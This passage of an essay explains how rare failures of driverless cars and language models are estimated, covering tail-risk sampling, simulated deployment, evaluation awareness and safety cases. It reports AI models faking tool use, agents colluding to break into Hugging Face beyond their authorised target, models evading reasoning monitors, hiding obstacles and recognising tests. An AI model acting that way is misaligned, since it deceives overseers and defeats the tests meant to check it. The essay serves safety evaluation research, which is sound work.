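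Failures of this kind may not appear in a count of injury crashes. A car that drives through a work zone and happens to hit no one has failed badly, but a test oracle that checks only for crashes will pass it.

Better records would make it easier to judge whether a driverless car is safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a safety monitor that can fail by braking when it shouldn't or by not braking when it should. Records that don't distinguish the two failures can lead an assessor to trust the monitor too much, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. It can be hard to tell which failure occurred, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. IIHS thinks the federal system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

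## How far tests support trust in language models and AI agents

Suppose a chatbot passes all of 10,000 tests drawn at random from the requests its users will send. By the zero-failure rule, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 requests in 10,000. It could still fail almost 300,000 times in a billion uses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, which is a billion uses in under ten hours. OpenAI would need about 7.5 billion tests without a failure to show with the same confidence, by testing alone, that ChatGPT fails less than once a day on average. Users send that many messages in about three days.

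Most failures are minor. Testers need to show that a failure is this rare only if it is severe, such as an answer that helps someone make a weapon, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deleting a company's database. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure.

### Rare questions and rare answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It normally picks each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so the same question can get different answers. The definition of the pfd still works if we count the random picks as part of the input. But a failure can be rare either because few questions cause it or because a common question causes it in very few answers.

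Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. For each request, they collected one answer built from the model's most likely token at each step, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

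| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge may explain some of the increase. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, it has about a 10% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its mistakes probably can't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

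### Extrapolating from the worst scores

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's elicitation probability as the chance that it gets a harmful answer. This probability is informative even when no test has failed. If a developer asks 1,000 questions and the model refuses them all, the refusals alone reveal little about the next 99,000. But if one of the refused questions had a 1 in 100 chance of getting a harmful answer, the next 99,000 probably include questions with a higher chance.

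One forecasting method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the sample. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of questions above a given score often falls along a straight line when plotted against that score. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score in a much larger set of questions.

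In terms of p, the straight line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. If that factor is 2, the worst p is replaced by its own square root each time, as in this invented example:

| Number of questions | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3 |

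A developer who tested a model on only 1,000 questions might never see a harmful answer, but could forecast that some question in a set of 100,000 would get one about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests about each of 19 dangerous substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed were typically wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to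 all the scores, did worse. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

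Their explanation is that the sample can lack a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that breaks the model. A million tests will probably include none, while ten billion uses will include about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model until its worst scores continue the line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But the training data have to include the rare kind of prompt, so the method probably can't help with a kind that nobody has collected.

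### Estimating a small probability directly

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on a narrower problem with a known answer. They gave random inputs, such as strings of English words, to tiny language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token as the most likely next token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each type to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

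Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and an altered version gives the same harmful answers 10,000 times as often. In 1,000 tries, the altered version gives about 100 harmful answers. Each is weighted by 1/10,000, so the estimate for the original model is 0.01 harmful answers in 1,000 tries, or 1 in 100,000.

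Another method uses the numbers inside the model just before it picks a token. It splits each run's numbers into two parts and combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. If the parts are independent, 65,536 runs provide 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling was the more accurate approach, but it has to find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible in practice. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating outputs as random.

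In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found other problems on similar small models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombining method tended to overestimate because the two parts are not really independent. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into stages. For example, eight stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a probability of 1 in 100 million. This method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, as they would be for a severe harm, the recombining method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

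Other researchers have moved on to whole answers from larger models. Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of their models by shifting the models' internal activity towards compliance, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's parameters instead. On models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, they estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For the events that were easiest to check, which had probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Liu and colleagues pause the model partway through many answers, copy the ones that seem to be heading towards the event and divide the weight of each among its copies, which requires no unsafe version of the model.

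However, an unsafe version can fail in different ways from the original. If the original sometimes leaks a password in French and the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually leave those leaks out, and no one could tell from the sample that they are missing. These methods also need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that doesn't, and applies it to two frontier models. It estimates how often they produce extremely costly outputs, but for prompts from an artificial distribution rather than from real use.

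### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests closer to the operational profile. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A third model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the model will misbehave in real use.

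The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rate of misbehaviour after release. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, they got it right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past.

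For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming they would all stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated computing environment and the real one. They say their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 with a perfect copy of the environment.

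The simulation can only find what is in its sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The sample also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a more capable model.

Testing a system on a sample of ordinary use also reveals little about how it will respond to people who are trying to make it fail. These people choose their inputs, as the attackers on PHP did, and with a language model they can reword a request as often as they like. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a model's refusal of one wording is weak evidence that it will refuse another.

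### Graders, updates, long tasks and copies

A language model's answers are so varied that testers usually need another model as the oracle, or grader. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release. If it misses some kind of deception, both the predicted and observed rates omit it, and the forecast still looks accurate. They also note that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to read in future models. A grader can also raise false alarms. If the true failure rate is 1 in a million and the grader wrongly flags 1 good reply in 100,000, about ten out of every eleven flags are wrong.

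Developers update their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. Between releases, developers also change a model's standing instructions, and the mix of users changes. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next.

Agents are also harder to test because their tasks can be long. A coding task can involve hundreds of actions, and if each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong, a task of 500 actions would go wrong 39% of the time. Actions in one task are not independent, because an early mistake can lead to others, so testers have to run whole tasks. They can't safely do this on live systems, because the agent might cause the damage they are testing for. Williams and colleagues instead had a model imitate the tools,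 using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When GPT-5.4 was shown a real session and a simulated one, it initially mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitating model the original session, the code and records of past tool use, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still detect the difference.

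Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, and they all have the same faults, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave can make many misbehave at the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack after communicating on an unauthorised message board. If each agent had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, we would expect only about one to have done so.

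### When a system can tell tests from use

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the emission controls fully on only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the problem, which researchers found by measuring exhaust on the road.

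Someone at Volkswagen wrote that rule on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text shows what tests look like. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If it affects how a model behaves, the model's behaviour in tests no longer represents its behaviour in use.

In 2025, researchers began to measure in earnest whether models can tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues had models classify transcripts as one or the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised the exact purpose of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves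 as its developers intend.

Other researchers looked for signals of the distinction in models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal grew steadily with model size across 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports scores above 0.7, on the same scale as before, for all six models studied. Such a signal may reflect only the format of the prompts, and it doesn't show that the model acts on the distinction.

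Williams and colleagues compared tests with real traffic for GPT-5.2. They counted how often a separate copy of the model judged a transcript to be a test, and how often the model's own reasoning mentioned being tested or considered how it would be graded:

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Detector judges the transcript to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight (alignment tests) | 62–76% | 0.12% |
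| Model states that it is in an alignment test (alignment tests) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |

In the worst case, a system might behave well whenever it recognises a test and misbehave at its usual rate otherwise. If it recognised 98.9% of tests, 10,000 clean tests would provide only as much evidence as about 110 tests it did not recognise, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 3 in 10,000 to nearly 3 in 100. If it recognised every test, clean results would put no bound on its failure rate in use.

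Salako and Zhao's limit for clustered failures applies here too. If an assessor gives a system a 50% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of behaving well only in tests, no number of clean tests can raise the assessor's confidence in its safety above about 83%.

The true situation may be much better than the worst case. Many of the cues that revealed a test were harmless, such as exam-style questions or a request to save a file called "solution.py", and a model that recognises a mathematics exam has little reason to answer differently. Awareness of being tested is more worrying in alignment tests, where it seemed to affect the model's decisions more often than in simulated deployment.

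Later models have made the problem harder to dismiss. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found more evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra than before. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of knowing that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

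One remedy is to test models in conditions that resemble real use, much as car exhaust can be measured on the road. In Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could receive in use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action under that distribution. The model would have no separate test to recognise, but nobody can yet make such an estimate for a large model.

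### Does a good record justify trust in an opaque system?

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends computational reliabilism, the view that scientists can be justified in believing the result of a computer simulation too complex for anyone to follow step by step. The process that produced the result must be reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program, from finding that different models agree, from a history of successes and failures, and from expert knowledge. We accept similar reasoning in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

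Some researchers want to understand models as well as test them. Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models whose reasoning they can follow when the stakes are high. She disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate, and there is good evidence that she is right about decisions based on a table of facts about a person. But nobody has built a model people can follow that writes and programs as well as a large language model does.

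Reliabilism also faces the old problem of specifying which process has to be reliable. A chatbot might be very reliable on ordinary questions and unreliable on questions from an attacker, while its reliability on tasks nobody has given it yet is unknown. The operational profile makes this dependence on inputs precise. A clean record justifies trust in an opaque system for inputs drawn from the profile that produced the record, if the oracle is good and the system hasn't changed. To that extent, Durán and Formanek are right. These conditions often fail for language models. Understanding how a model works could then justify trust where a record can't, just as a bridge engineer who learns that the lorries will be heavier can use physics to work out whether the bridge will hold. The trouble with demanding such understanding is that nobody has more than partial explanations of these models.

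Researchers on assurance cases take a more practical approach, in which developers state every assumption and let others challenge it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four arguments a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even if it could, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. Evaluation awareness most directly weakens the argument from trustworthiness, but it can also weaken the argument from inability if a system deliberately does badly in tests of dangerous skills.

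Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers writing an assurance case list "defeaters", or reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and then answer each one or accept the remaining doubt. An obvious defeater for almost any case based on tests would be that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they say that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of critical components, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore put as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can check.

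In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model couldn't give much help with cyberattacks. They report that it was hard to put numbers on their confidence, but that trying to do so improved the argument. An exact figure for a whole case would therefore be hard to defend, but a list of defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) shows outsiders what to check.

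### How developers argue for release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under OpenAI's own rules. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI couldn't argue that the model was incapable of serious harm, the case for release rests on safeguards and on evidence about how the model behaves.

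Some of that evidence comes from a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra's rate was 0%. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of runs. If there were no violations in 100 runs, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In about half of its runs, Astra also reasoned about how it would be graded, so the result may not carry over to work that doesn't look like a test.

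OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a forecast from simulated deployment, based on the company's internal coding traffic, and results from Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended it to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Transformer also quotes the company admitting that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it tried to hide its abilities in tests. This is a defeater in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, and OpenAI does not answer it.

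The case for trusting GPT-6.2 Astra rests mostly on a comparison with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models score about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and take fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A comparison like this is easier to support than an absolute failure rate, because some errors in the tests affect old and new models alike. But if the new models are better at recognising tests, that could explain part of any improvement.

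### What outside evaluators can check

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological misuse before the model's release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the organisation got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio could test versions that the public never sees, including one without biological safeguards. This matters because a model's refusal does not show what it could do if someone got past its safeguards.

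SecureBio also found a gap in a second layer of defence, the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology in one early version, which left only that training. This version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although earlier models had refused in the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. All the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

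Outside testing made the product safer here, but the clean result after the repair is weaker evidence than a clean result on the first attempt would have been, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed. As with a repaired shutdown program, a fresh set of requests would better show whether the repair had removed the underlying fault or only the failures that SecureBio happened to find. The updated versions arrived on 6 November, which left a week to test them.

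Outsiders can also run their own simulated deployments. Williams and colleagues did this using 100,000 public WildChat conversations for each of three models. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. Forecasts from the public data correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. For the kinds of misbehaviour where graders normally read the reasoning, hiding it raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance. WildChat consists of ordinary chats from 2023 and 2024, so it offers little help in checking an agent that works through hundreds of steps on a company's computers.
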